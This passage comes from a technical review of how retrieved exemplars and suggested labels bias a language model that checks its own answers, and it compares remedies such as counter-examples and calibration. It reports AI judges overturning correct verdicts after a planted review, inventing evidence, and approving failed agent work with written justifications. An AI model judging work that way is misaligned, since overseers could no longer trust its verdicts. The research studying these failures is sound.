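By that standard, the company's prompt is fairly mild. "Suggested label: praise" doesn't attribute the label to an expert, and "Is the suggested label right?" is a request to check it. This wording should bias the model toward the label less than the wording in Brown's experiment did, and "possible label" might reduce the bias further. "Our classifier has determined that this is praise" would be much closer to the condition in which correct verdicts were overturned.

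Trusting an expert isn't irrational in itself, and the judges had no reason to expect a false note, but many of these reversals were errors because the judges had already found the answer. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then marked the work as a failure anyway. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, one of them Opus 4.7 itself, classify the harmful reversals. The panel attributed 67 and 75 per cent of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals to this kind of error, which Brown and colleagues call over-trust. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too early or invented evidence.

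Warning the judge reduced both harmful reversals and useful corrections. Without a warning, the note led Sonnet 4.6 to reverse 18 per cent of its correct verdicts and correct 30 per cent of its wrong ones. One line telling the judge to ignore earlier reviews and rely on the evidence reduced these figures to 5 and 12 per cent. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement left harmful reversals almost unchanged, at 16 per cent, and reduced corrections to 19 per cent. The company would face a similar trade-off, because an instruction to distrust the suggested label could also make the model reject good suggestions.

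### Does reasoning make the verdict fairer?

Reasoning gives a model a chance to notice "again" in the customer's message and connect it with annoyance. In the web tasks, the verifier approved 56 per cent of failed attempts without written reasoning, 53 per cent with it, and 45 per cent with a longer built-in reasoning mode. On desktop tasks, the figures were 40, 37 and 27 per cent. Reasoning reduced wrong approvals on both sets of tasks, but a large share remained, and Andrade and colleagues found that models wrote justifications for the failures they approved.

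Investigating more doesn't always protect a judge against a suggestion. In Brown's experiment, the two Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often on items where they took more steps, while the two open-weight judges reversed them less often on such items. The correlations were weak (between −0.27 and +0.23), and harder items probably take more steps, so this doesn't show that investigating caused the reversals.

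Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's initial view affects its reasoning. They recorded the probabilities that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave to multiple-choice answers before any reasoning, and used entropy to measure how firm that view was. The models then wrote out their reasoning and answered again.

Most of the detailed analysis concerns Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When the model was initially confident in an answer, its reasoning was shorter, contained more support for that answer and less argument against the alternatives, and usually ended with the same answer. This held even when the answer was wrong. Keeping a confident answer is often sensible, so the cases where the model was confident but wrong are better evidence of bias.

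The researchers also gave each of two models the other's reasoning on questions where that reasoning was sufficient but contradicted the receiving model's initial answer. The receiving model accepted the conclusion in only 38 to 51 per cent of cases when its view was firm, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 57 to 83 per cent when its view was weak.

This is consistent with Kawada and Kellis's finding that models give their initial leanings too little weight, because a model can underweight a strong initial leaning and still favor the same answer. For example, if the initial odds are 50:1, halving the log odds still leaves odds of about 7:1.

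Wan and colleagues rank everyday knowledge as the task most exposed to this bias, followed by social situations, with physical common sense and multi-step factual questions well behind. They ranked the tasks by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge each needs, then compared the ranking with how much reasoning improved accuracy, and the two match only loosely. As they expected, reasoning lowered Mistral's accuracy on everyday knowledge by 2 points and raised it on algebra by 13. But it raised OLMo2's accuracy on everyday knowledge by 14 points, more than on any other task except algebra, which they attribute to OLMo2's weaker initial views.

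Sorting the customer's message takes interpretation and unstated knowledge, so it resembles the tasks exposed to confirmation bias. But the model initially favored complaint only weakly, answering complaint six times and praise four times. Wan's results suggest that such a model is unlikely to keep answering complaint and more likely to follow its own written reasoning. In the verification prompt, it writes that reasoning after seeing five praise examples and a suggested label.

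### Stating expectations first

Andrade and colleagues found a simple way to reduce this influence without retraining the model. The verifier first receives only the task and an opening screenshot, and describes what a successful attempt should involve. It then judges the agent's full attempt with that description in its prompt.

| Verifier | Wrong work approved, before → after | Correct work approved, before → after |
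|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% → 35% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% → 24% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 22% → 13% | 86% → 85% |

The verifier became stricter, and some of the attempts it stopped approving were ones the scripts had passed too easily. One agent, for example, bought the first search result without checking that it was the cheapest. In a practical test on web tasks, an agent completed 45 per cent alone, 46 per cent with the ordinary verifier supervising, and 54 per cent with the two-step verifier. The ordinary verifier raised token use to 1.5 times that of the agent alone, and the two-step verifier raised it to 2.2 times.

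The company could adapt this by asking the model, before showing it any examples or a suggested label, what a pleased customer and an annoyed one would each write about an automatic update. The model might then mention that annoyed customers write "again". Nobody seems to have tested whether a model still relies on expectations it wrote in advance after seeing five examples that all have the same label.

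### Exemplars that show labels and exemplars that show verdicts

So far, the exemplars in the running example have shown task labels, meaning a message and the word "praise". If the company records its past checks, it could show verdicts instead:

```
"Great app, it just works."               Suggested: praise   Right? True
"Great update, everything runs faster."   Suggested: praise   Right? True
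(three more, all True)

"Great, it updated itself again."         Suggested: praise   Right?
```

Copying "praise" can't raise P(True) when the retrieved examples show task labels. If they show verdicts instead, "True" already appears five times in the slot the model has to fill, which makes the prompt much closer to the ones that led Liu's small models to repeat one label.

The two formats should also behave differently when the suggested label is "complaint". Five "praise" task labels should lower P(True) for complaint, but five "True" verdicts might raise it, because a model that copies the verdict will approve any suggestion. Suppose the verdict format gives 0.96 when the suggested label is praise and 0.80 when it is complaint. After the correction for general agreement described earlier, the odds for praise are only about 2.4:1, a probability of 71 per cent.

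Unanimous verdicts can also easily occur by chance. If reviewers agreed with 90 per cent of past suggestions, five records drawn at random will all be labelled "True" 59 per cent of the time. Records become more one-sided as the system performs better.

*Corrective In-Context Learning* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) provides the best evidence of what unanimous verdicts can do, although it failed in its aim of improving models by showing them their earlier mistakes. Each of eight exemplars showed a text, the model's predicted label, and the correct label. The prompt then gave a new text with the model's prediction and asked for the correct label. The experiment covered four models of 6 to 8 billion parameters on 17 datasets.

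Each of these exemplars shows whether a prediction was right, though none contains "True" or "False". The table shows macro-F1, multiplied by 100, for classifying film reviews into two labels. Each cell gives the score with ordinary exemplars, then the score after the model saw the predictions and corrections.

| Exemplars with a wrong prediction | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-J 6B |
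|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of eight | 92 → 92 | 92 → 92 | 94 → 94 | 83 → 83 |
| Two | 91 → 91 | 91 → 91 | 92 → 93 | 73 → 74 |
| Four | 90 → 86 | 90 → 89 | 92 → 95 | 81 → 81 |
| Six | 85 → 41 | 86 → 69 | 92 → 86 | 69 → 41 |
| All eight | 86 → 13 | 88 → 11 | 91 → 10 | 72 → 21 |

When every earlier prediction was right, the models apparently just repeated their proposed labels. Llama and Mistral had the same average scores before and after verification on all 17 datasets, including some on which they had done badly. The scores collapsed when every earlier prediction was wrong. Difficult exemplars can't explain the collapse, because the same texts with ordinary labels still gave scores of 72 to 91 on the film reviews.

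Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that the corrections confused the models. On tasks with two labels, however, the models seem to have learned the rule "the proposed label is always wrong" and applied it to every review. A model that is right 86 per cent of the time would be right 14 per cent of the time if it reversed every answer, and Llama scored 13 per cent. Mistral and Qwen also scored about what full reversal would give.

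That rule is a reasonable inference from eight wrong predictions out of eight. It failed because the researchers had picked exemplars that the model got wrong, which made its predictions look less reliable than they were. Five past suggestions that all happened to be right could similarly bias the company's model towards approval. The experiment used randomly chosen exemplars and asked for a label instead of a True/False verdict, so it doesn't show how large that effect would be.

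Ahmad and colleagues also used verdict exemplars, and their judge became much more lenient when three of the four verdicts were Yes. They explain the one-sided effect by an existing lean towards Yes, but their results with balanced prompts don't show that lean. With one balanced set, for instance, the judge wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42.

Their prompts with a single exemplar, where the verdict is always unanimous, support an effect less strongly than the averages suggest. On the first dataset, the judge accepted about 58 and 64 per cent of answers with the two Yes exemplars, and 53 and 59 per cent with the two No exemplars. With a fifth exemplar, which they left out of this comparison, it accepted 71 per cent. The choice of exemplar seems to have mattered at least as much as its verdict, although in these runs the exemplars also influenced the model that wrote the answers.

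Balancing the verdicts is easy, and developers already do something similar in training. The method in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) puts equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in each batch, because a model's own answers are often mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later. In a prompt, the company could use each stored message twice, once with "praise" and the verdict "True" and once with "complaint" and the verdict "False". This removes the advantage of copying "True" without requiring any stored complaints. The evidence remains just as one-sided, because every message that contains "great" is still praise.

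### Do the exemplars and the check reinforce each other?

No published experiment seems to have changed the task labels of retrieved exemplars and measured the effect on a model's verification of its own answer. Phalod tested self-verification without exemplars. Ahmad and colleagues varied verdicts, but their judge assessed another model's answers, and no set of four verdicts was unanimous. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense used the model's own predictions and unanimous feedback, but they did not use similar exemplars or ask a True/False question. Any claim about the combined effect of exemplar labels and self-verification is therefore an inference.

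Results from first-pass labelling suggest that unanimity matters more than a mild imbalance. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested 197 two-label tasks with eight exemplars each, varying the mix from four of each label to all eight of one. For most tasks, imbalance had little effect unless it was severe. A milder imbalance strongly affected Ahmad's judge, which might mean that verdicts are easier to distort than task labels, but that result comes from one judge model and one set of exemplars.

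If the exemplars and verification act independently, their effects on the odds should multiply. In the invented results from the earlier crossed-test example, the five exemplars multiplied the odds for praise by 6, and verification alone multiplied them by 1.5. Together they would raise the odds from 2:3 to 6:1, a probability of 0.86, which is below the company's threshold of 0.9.

The combined effect of the suggestion and the exemplars could be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. After five "praise" labels, suggesting "praise" again adds little new information, and the True/False format stops the model from copying the label directly. The combined effect could also be larger, because the suggestion gives the model a conclusion to support and the exemplars provide evidence for it, which matters most when the message is ambiguous. When the exemplars carry task labels, the two effects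 seem more likely to partly overlap than to multiply. When they carry verdicts that are all "True", copying the verdict would further bias the model towards approval.

The two influences can also oppose each other, depending on where the suggestion comes from. A system that verifies the model's most common free answer would suggest "complaint" for this message, and one that verifies a single random answer would do so about six times in ten. The five praise labels would then count against the suggestion, while any lean towards approval would favour it. In a system that takes its suggestion from the retrieved exemplars, as the trade-finance system does, unanimous labels always match the suggestion.

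## Does showing counter-examples bring the second answer back?

If five praise exemplars push a model towards "praise", an obvious remedy is to show it some complaints too. A complaint that resembles the new message is a counter-exemplar. Contrastive retrieval makes sure the prompt contains some, by searching the store separately for each candidate answer:

1. Ask the open question several times and keep every distinct answer as a candidate.
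2. For each candidate, search only the stored messages with that label, and take the m most similar to the new message.
3. Interleave the exemplars so that neither label fills one end of the list.
4. Suggest each candidate in a separate prompt and ask for True or False.
5. Repeat step 4 with the labels' places in the list swapped, and average the log-odds.

Searching within each label stops common labels from crowding out rare ones, but it can't help if nobody has stored a complaint. The first step can also miss a label. One with a probability of 0.05 is missing from ten free answers 60 per cent of the time. With only two labels, the company can skip that step and search for both.

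In the running example, with m set to 3, the exemplars might be:

```
"Great app, it just works."                       praise
"Great, another update I never asked for."        complaint
"It updated itself again and lost my settings."   complaint
"Great that it saves my files by itself."         praise
"Great update, everything runs faster."           praise
"Great, now it crashes every morning."            complaint
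```

Suppose, as before, that each praise exemplar doubles the odds for praise, and that each complaint halves them. The odds become

2/3 × 2³ × (1/2)³ = 2/3

or a probability of 40 per cent, which is where free generation left it. Complaint is a live candidate again, and the message would go to a person.

### What equal numbers leave out

The cancellation would happen for almost any message, because the system is set in advance to show three exemplars of each label. The evidence about the message therefore comes only from the quality of the matches, not from the number of praise labels. If the complaints are close parallels and each divides the odds of praise by 3, the probability of praise falls to 16 per cent. If they are poor matches and each divides the odds by only 1.5, it rises to 61 per cent.

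Whether a return to 40 per cent is an improvement depends on how much evidence the five praise labels provided. If they provided none, 40 per cent is right. But in the earlier hidden-label check, unanimous praise was four times as common for praise messages as for complaints, so the right answer was 73 per cent, and forcing the labels to balance discards that evidence.

The company could recover it by measuring how much better the praise exemplars match:

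g = average cosine to the three praise exemplars − average cosine to the three complaints

Repeating the hidden-label check with g would give a likelihood ratio for each size of gap. The system could then multiply the free-generation odds by that ratio, without having the verifier weigh any labels.

### Does balance make models more accurate?

Researchers have tested only one of the methods in this section, a memory of right and wrong solutions, on a model that checks its own answers. The evidence on balanced labels is mixed and comes from first-pass classification.

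Balancing the labels reduced accuracy most in a study of tabular data, such as records of loan applicants or suspicious websites. Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, gave models either the eight nearest rows or eight label-balanced rows chosen from the nearest 32. Balancing lowered the average accuracy of Gemma 3 12B from 84.2 to 76.7 per cent and that of Qwen3-8B from 82.6 to 72.0 per cent. Accuracy fell on all 19 datasets.

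The nearest rows were good evidence in these datasets, since a distance-weighted vote among them was right 85.5 per cent of the time without a language model. When all eight neighbours agreed, the models rarely chose a different label, and their accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of the vote's. When five to seven agreed, departing from the majority label lowered the models' accuracy. When the neighbours were naturally split four to four, three of the four models beat the vote, by up to 3.6 points. However, all four did worse than the vote when the split neighbours were also far from the new row.

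That last result suggests that distant counter-exemplars can hurt. It also makes the main comparison harder to interpret, because balancing the labels replaced near rows with more distant ones. Some of the loss may come from distance rather than balance.

Results were better on text tasks. *CLL-RetICL* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of choosing exemplars for Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large. One method took the three nearest texts for each label, which is contrastive retrieval without the verification step. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

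| Task | No exemplars | Nearest texts | Nearest three per label | Lin's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.7 | 94.2 | 93.3 | 95.3 |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 68.1 | 72.4 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Emotions (CARER) | 57.5 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 72.9 |
| News topics (BBC) | 91.2 | 92.9 | 90.6 | 91.5 |

Taking three examples per label raised scores by 8 points on grammar and lowered them by 1 to 2 points on reviews and news. This makes sense if balancing the labels hurts most where similar texts tend to share a label. News articles about similar events usually belong under the same topic, but a grammatical sentence can closely resemble an ungrammatical one in subject matter. Sarcasm seems closer to grammar in this respect. Four datasets are too few to establish this pattern, though, and the grammar result includes a Llama score that the paper gives as 74.5 in one place and 64.5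 in another. With the lower figure, the average gain on grammar would be 5 points.

Balance also seems to help with rare labels. Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, compared random examples with random sets with equal numbers of each label. In a set of tweets where 9 per cent expressed optimism, balance raised the F1 score for that label from 0.57 to 0.62 with Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.44 to 0.50 with Mixtral, and from 0.62 to 0.63 with Llama 3.3 70B. Average gains across all labels and tasks were smaller, at about 2 points for the 8B model in the best arrangement.

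Wang and colleagues balanced the exemplars for every row, including easy ones. The company could use contrastive retrieval only when the free answers differ. Most messages would then keep their ordinary neighbours, which should avoid much of the extra work, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

### Which complaints to show

The nearest complaint isn't necessarily the most useful counter-example. Five sincere messages containing "great" fit both the rule that "great" means praise and the rule that a message is praise if the customer is pleased. A complaint without the word also fits both rules, but a sarcastic complaint that uses "great" rules out the first. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared exemplars that identify the intended rule with ambiguous ones, in tasks such as matching a country to a sport. The identifying exemplars led to higher accuracy, and the difference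 generally grew as the prompt contained more of them.

*Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) presents AMBIG-ICL, an early method that looks for informative exemplars among a model's past mistakes. The model first scores every label for the new text without exemplars, and the method keeps the two likeliest. It then goes down the list of similar texts and applies up to three filters. Gao and colleagues tested it with two sizes of Flan-PaLM 2 on tasks with 4, 5 and 28 labels. The last column of the table shows how deep the search went for one task, sorting sexist posts into four categories.

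| Filter on the exemplars | Average F1 gain over plain retrieval | Neighbours searched to find four |
|---|---|---|
| True label is one of the two likeliest | 1.5 points | 16 |
| The model also got the exemplar wrong | 2.2 points | 55 |
| Its wrong answer was also one of the two | 2.6 points | More than 250 |

The method beat plain retrieval even though it had to go far down the list for exemplars. With the smaller model, plain retrieval had done slightly worse than using no exemplars, so part of the method's gain there only offset that loss.

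Gao and colleagues attribute the improvement to copying. On average, 44.2 per cent of the exemplars their method chose had the new text's true label, compared with 30.9 per cent for plain retrieval. The method thus uses the copying effect and is not designed to weaken it.

Showing counter-examples doesn't generally make the model less certain again. On the 28-label task, the larger model's average entropy was 1.92 bits without exemplars, 1.70 bits with them, and 1.43 bits after the first filter was applied. Gao and colleagues count lower entropy as an improvement, and the larger model's F1 was also higher when its entropy was lower. However, they didn't check whether the more confident probabilities were calibrated.

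The first filter would have no effect for the company, because "complaint" and "praise" are the only two labels. The filter for past mistakes is more promising because it would find sarcastic complaints that the model had read as praise, which are the relevant precedents for this message. But it would also discard most of the sincere praise, which the model gets right, so the set could become one-sided toward complaints. Applying the filter separately within each label would prevent that, but this is untested.

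Lin's method has the opposite preference. It gives each stored text s with label y a score that depends on the new message q and on the label names themselves. With two labels and the paper's default weight of 1, the formula reduces to

score = cos(q, s) + cos(s, y) − cos(s, other label)

so an exemplar scores higher if its wording resembles the name of its own label. This favours typical complaints. The sarcastic "Great, another update I never asked for" may well lie closer to the word "praise" than to "complaint". Suppose its three cosines are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.35, for a score of 0.65. A plain complaint with cosines of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.15 scores 0.85 and takes its place. Typical exemplars improved accuracy on all four of Lin's tasks compared with the nearest three per label, but for a sarcastic message the score might remove the best precedent.

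A counter-exemplar can also be close in topic but useless. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) gives an example from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that depend on unstated facts. For a question about space exploration, plain retrieval found exemplars about Apollo missions and the Moon, but none contained the missing fact. On average, every retrieval method tested did worse on this dataset than using no exemplars. A minimum similarity score wouldn't solve this, because the exemplars were already similar in topic. The company would need to check whether its retrieved complaints contain anything about tone.

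### When correct counter-examples mislead

Even a correctly labelled exemplar can make a model less accurate. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an exemplar's usefulness as

usefulness = error rate without the exemplar − error rate with it

which is negative if the exemplar does harm. They gave models 32 correctly labelled film-review sentences and edited between a quarter and all of them to reverse their sentiment. For example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence calling a film wonderful, and changed its label from positive to negative. All the labels were still right, and the prompt stated the task.

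These edits reduced accuracy on ordinary reviews in model families from Llama 2 to Gemma 4, sometimes to below the accuracy with no exemplars. Across the paper's tasks, accuracy tended to fall most in smaller models and when a larger share of the exemplars was edited. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a model uses its exemplars to infer both the task and the kind of input to expect, so after many negated sentences it may infer a reversal where there is none.

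Like the counter-examples the company wants, the edited reviews pair positive words with a negative label. Showing the model three sarcastic complaints might bring back "complaint" for this message, but it might also lead the model to label sincere thanks as complaints. The company should therefore test the counter-examples on both sincere and sarcastic messages.

Exemplar order is another source of error, as it was for the single corrective exemplar described earlier. Alternating the labels doesn't remove this problem, because one label still has to come last. Szczęsny and colleagues changed only the order of the exemplars in a task where models classified tweets as sarcastic or not. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.78 when alternating exemplars ended with a sarcastic tweet and 0.71 when they ended with a sincere one. The difference was 3.5 points for Mixtral and less than 1 point for Llama 3.3 70B.

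Running both orders and averaging the results, as in step 5, should cancel most of this effect, but it doubles the number of prompts. Strictly alternating the labels is also a problem, because the small models Liu tested tended to continue the pattern. The sample prompt avoids this by using the order praise, complaint, complaint, praise, praise, complaint.

Developers who fine-tune a verifier can also try to reduce copying during training. Malu and colleagues found more blind copying in models trained with only the most similar examples, while models trained with only random examples gained little from a closely related example when one was available. To address both problems, they mix three kinds of training prompt: those with only random examples, those with only the nearest, and those with one similar example among random ones. They also add a few paraphrases of the training input with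 the right output.

Models given the mixed training stayed accurate both with and without close neighbours, and they copied less from scrambled prompts than models trained on nearest neighbours. The training contrasted relevant examples with irrelevant ones, not examples with different labels, and the tasks were translation, database queries and command parsing. A verifier trained this way might learn to ignore poor matches but could still follow five close matches that share the wrong label.

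### Checking answers against right and wrong solutions

The one method tested on self-verification contrasts right and wrong solutions instead of task labels. Li, Wu and Boulet (2026) call it contrastive reflection memory in *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm*. They run a model several times on each training question and store a right solution if at least one attempt is right. Otherwise, a teacher model, GPT-5 mini, explains the mistake and writes a corrected solution and a general principle, which are all stored with a shortened version of the wrong answer.

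The model answers a new question, then compares its answer with the most relevant stored entries to decide whether it is correct. If the answer passes, a second check rejects it when the model's uncertainty, measured by entropy, is above a threshold. If either check rejects the answer, the model starts from scratch with the entries in its prompt.

On four benchmarks with Llama 3.1 8B, this verifier had a higher F1 score than five others, including the method by Lee and colleagues that reuses labelled examples. But the score reflects both the memory and the entropy check, so we can't tell from it how much the contrasting solutions contributed. The entropy check alone might catch the customer's message, because free generation gave an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1.

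Li and colleagues also tried putting the memory in the first prompt, with no checking step. The table shows the average percentage accuracy across nine benchmarks covering mathematics, common sense, puzzles, law and news headlines.

| Procedure | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worked examples, no check | 61.2 | 64.2 |
| Memory in the first prompt, no check | 66.0 | 68.2 |
| Memory used to check and, if needed, answer again | 69.9 | 68.1 |

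For Llama, checking added no benefit beyond seeing the memory at the start. For GPT-3.5, it added almost 4 points, but this gain came from one set of hard arithmetic problems, where accuracy rose from 44.6 to 64.0 per cent. Of the other eight benchmarks, checking helped on four and hurt on four.

Ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, suggest that right and wrong solutions both help. On the same arithmetic problems, GPT-3.5 scored 68.6 per cent with the full memory, 64.4 without the right solutions and 64.2 without the wrong ones. However, these tests used the answer key to identify which first attempts were wrong. They therefore show that contrast helped the model write a better second answer, but do not test whether it helps the model detect a bad first one.

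Retrieval also helped. Without the answer key, replacing retrieved entries with a fixed set lowered accuracy from 64.0 to 54.6 per cent. Using the same few examples of sarcasm in every prompt might likewise help the company less than choosing complaints for each message.

Entries with full solutions are much longer than labelled messages, and long exemplars can lower accuracy. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy was 68.1 per cent with random exemplars but 26.5 per cent with retrieved ones, and attributes the drop to length and distraction. Li and colleagues limit the risk by keeping three entries after ranking.

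*Beyond Surface Imitation* (2026) uses a related idea to revise answers about images and text. It retrieves pairs of worse and better answers. Its query again includes the model's current guess, but each result at least contains a better alternative. The company could store its own past errors in the same form, with the message, the label the model proposed and the label a person chose instead.

### Asking the model to look for the opposite

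An easier remedy is to tell the model to look for counter-examples itself. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in *Failing to Falsify* (2026) with a version of Wason's number game. In each of 45 rounds, the model guessed the hidden rule, proposed three numbers, and learned whether they fitted.

They tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. With Think-in-Opposites, the model has to pick one property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. With Dual-Goal, it has to find two complementary rules, called DAX and MED, and each test is labeled with one of those names instead of "yes" or "no". The idea is that a person will then see a MED result less as a failure and more as information about a second rule.

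The study tested eight models, three of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of eleven settings. The table gives the average share of games in which the model found the rule.

| | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six settings with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five settings without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report an average improvement from 42 to 56 per cent, but that average applies only to the settings with reasoning. Without reasoning, Dual-Goal made models perform worse on average, perhaps because they had trouble keeping track of two rules.

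Models that ran more tests against their own guesses tended to find the rule more often. Other factors matter too, since turning on reasoning in three Qwen3 models raised their success rates even though the ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell. The game also favours disconfirming tests because its hidden rules are mostly broad, as in Wason's original.

The bigger difference from self-verification is that the game gives a truthful answer to every test. When the company's model checks whether "Great, it updated itself again" might be a complaint, it produces an argument but gets no new facts. An instruction to consider the opposite can prompt a reading the model could already produce, whereas a retrieved complaint shows how this company labelled a similar message. As we saw earlier, telling search agents to look for opposing evidence helped some models and hurt another.

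Training can make the habit more general. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites. They then gave it competition mathematics problems, told it whenever an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five more attempts. It solved 60 per cent of the problems in one set, up from 33 per cent before the training. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter version were small enough to be due to chance. Because the model was told when it was wrong, these results are evidence about its ability to revise answers, not to detect mistakes.

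The company could combine the two remedies, though this too is untested. The model would first write two messages about the same update, one as a pleased customer and one as an annoyed customer. The system would then search the stored praise with the first and the stored complaints with the second. Searching with an invented complaint such as "Great, it updated itself again and I lost an hour's work" might turn up sarcastic precedents that a search with the original wording would miss, and the labels in the prompt would still come from real decisions.

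## Do more samples or different scoring help?

Counter-examples work by changing the prompt. A developer might prefer to keep the same examples and instead run the check more times or score the answers differently.

### Repeating the same prompt

Running the same one-sided prompt more times can't recover the lost answer. If the model assigns "praise" a probability of 0.96 on each run, twenty independent verdicts will all be "praise" 44 per cent of the time (0.96²⁰). The chance that "complaint" gets at least half of them is about one in a billion, so a majority vote will almost always choose "praise".

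More samples measure the 0.96 more precisely but don't show whether it is right. For a one-word verdict, a single call is enough to calculate P(True). Written reasoning makes the runs more varied, but every run still starts from the same five praise labels. Raising the temperature doesn't help either. At temperature 2, odds of 24:1 fall to their square root, about 4.9:1, whether or not 24:1 was right.

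### Changing the context

A second run adds information only if its prompt differs, for example by using other exemplars, no exemplars or different wording. *Stability of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a way to measure how much an answer depends on the exemplars. For each input, the method draws 50 pairs of exemplar sets and computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two output distributions in each pair. This divergence is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. An input is stable if the divergence is below a tolerance, such as 0.05 or 0.10, for most pairs.

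The company already has two distributions to compare. Free generation gave praise a probability of 0.40, and verification gave it 0.96. The average is 0.68, which has an entropy of 0.90 bits, while the separate entropies average 0.61 bits. The divergence is therefore 0.30 bits (0.21 with natural logarithms), well above both tolerances.

Redrawing the exemplars helps only if the new sets have different labels. If the twenty nearest messages are all praise, any five drawn from them will be too, and the answer will look stable only because the exemplars are one-sided. A run with no exemplars avoids this and can also be more accurate. In *ConspirED* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B identified traits of conspiracy theories in texts. Twenty similar exemplars lowered its F1 score by 1 to 2 points compared with written guidelines alone. According to the paper, similarity search amplified an imbalance among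 the traits and biased the model towards the prominent ones.

A system can also keep trying new exemplars until it finds a promising set. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains small judge models to predict whether a language model will answer a given query correctly with a given set. The system then draws random sets until a judge accepts one. If the budget runs out first, it attaches a risk tag. Across five classification datasets and two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, this method had the highest average accuracy of those compared. The company could send tagged messages to a person, but a judge trained mostly on sincere messages might accept five praise exemplars for a sarcastic message.

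### Combining agreement with confidence

Extra samples are more useful when the system combines two kinds of evidence from them. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, had three open reasoning models answer questions from 17 tasks and state how confident they were. Agreement is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Confidence is the average that those samples stated. The combined score is

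½ × agreement + ½ × confidence

The table shows the AUROC of each score.

| Subject | Confidence, 5 samples | Agreement, 5 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.797 | 0.761 | 0.842 | 0.868 |
| Science and engineering | 0.779 | 0.732 | 0.802 | 0.815 |
| Humanities | 0.723 | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.764 |

In all three areas, two samples scored by a weighted combination of the two measures did better than eight samples scored by either measure alone. The exact weights hardly mattered. The gain was largest when the two measures were least correlated, which suggests that combining them helped because they provided different information.

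More samples would help much less if every sample used the company's verification prompt, because agreement and confidence would both be close to 0.96, and so would their average. Averaging is more useful if agreement comes from free generation and confidence from verification. The "praise" label then scores (0.40 + 0.96) / 2, or 0.68, and the message goes to a person.

### Checking every candidate

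In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) present DINCo, a method that combines generation and verification in a similar way. They argue that a model that has little information about a claim may assign it higher confidence simply because the claim is in the prompt. Such a model might assign 60 per cent confidence to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60 per cent to the claim that he was born in 1990.

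DINCo therefore has the model generate rival answers and checks each one in its own prompt. It then calculates

normalised confidence = P(True) for the answer / total P(True) for all candidates

DINCo divides the answer's confidence by the total only when the total exceeds 1, and it gives less weight to rivals that repeat or don't contradict the answer. The final score averages this normalised confidence with the answer's share of the free samples. With ten model calls, DINCo gave better-calibrated scores than agreement alone did with 100.

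In the earlier example, the verifier gave 0.96 for praise and 0.40 for complaint, so the normalised confidence in praise is 0.96 / 1.36, or 0.71. Averaging this with the free share of 0.40 gives 0.55, compared with 0.86 from the log-odds correction. The log-odds correction assumes that a tendency to agree multiplies the odds, while DINCo assumes that it multiplies the probability. Nobody seems to have tested either assumption with unanimous exemplars.

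Dividing each candidate's score by the sum of the scores can correct for a general tendency to agree, but not for the effect of one-sided labels. DINCo assumes that suggesting a candidate inflates its score by about the same factor for every candidate, but five examples labeled praise should raise the score for praise and lower the score for complaint. If praise scores 0.96 and complaint 0.04, the scores already add up to 1, so dividing by their sum changes nothing.

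In that case, averaging with the free samples protects the message by giving a score of 0.68. Because the normalised confidence can't exceed 1, the final score can reach 0.9 only if at least 80 per cent of the free answers agree. One-sided exemplars therefore can't push a message with a 60/40 split past the company's threshold, but the drawback is that very good exemplars can't either.

Listing all the candidates in one verification prompt takes less compute than checking each separately. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared prompts with and without such a list. They credit the idea of including the list to Kadavath and colleagues. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B on factual questions with one right answer. The prompts contained no retrieved examples.

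| How the system measures confidence | AUROC, one answer shown | AUROC, candidates listed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "True" | 0.729 | 0.760 |
| Share of "True" among sampled verdicts | 0.681 | 0.626 |

Listing both labels helped only when the system read the token's probability. It also made the model more overconfident, raising average confidence from 79 to 88 per cent although only 48 per cent of the answers were right. A company that lists both labels would therefore have to set its threshold again.

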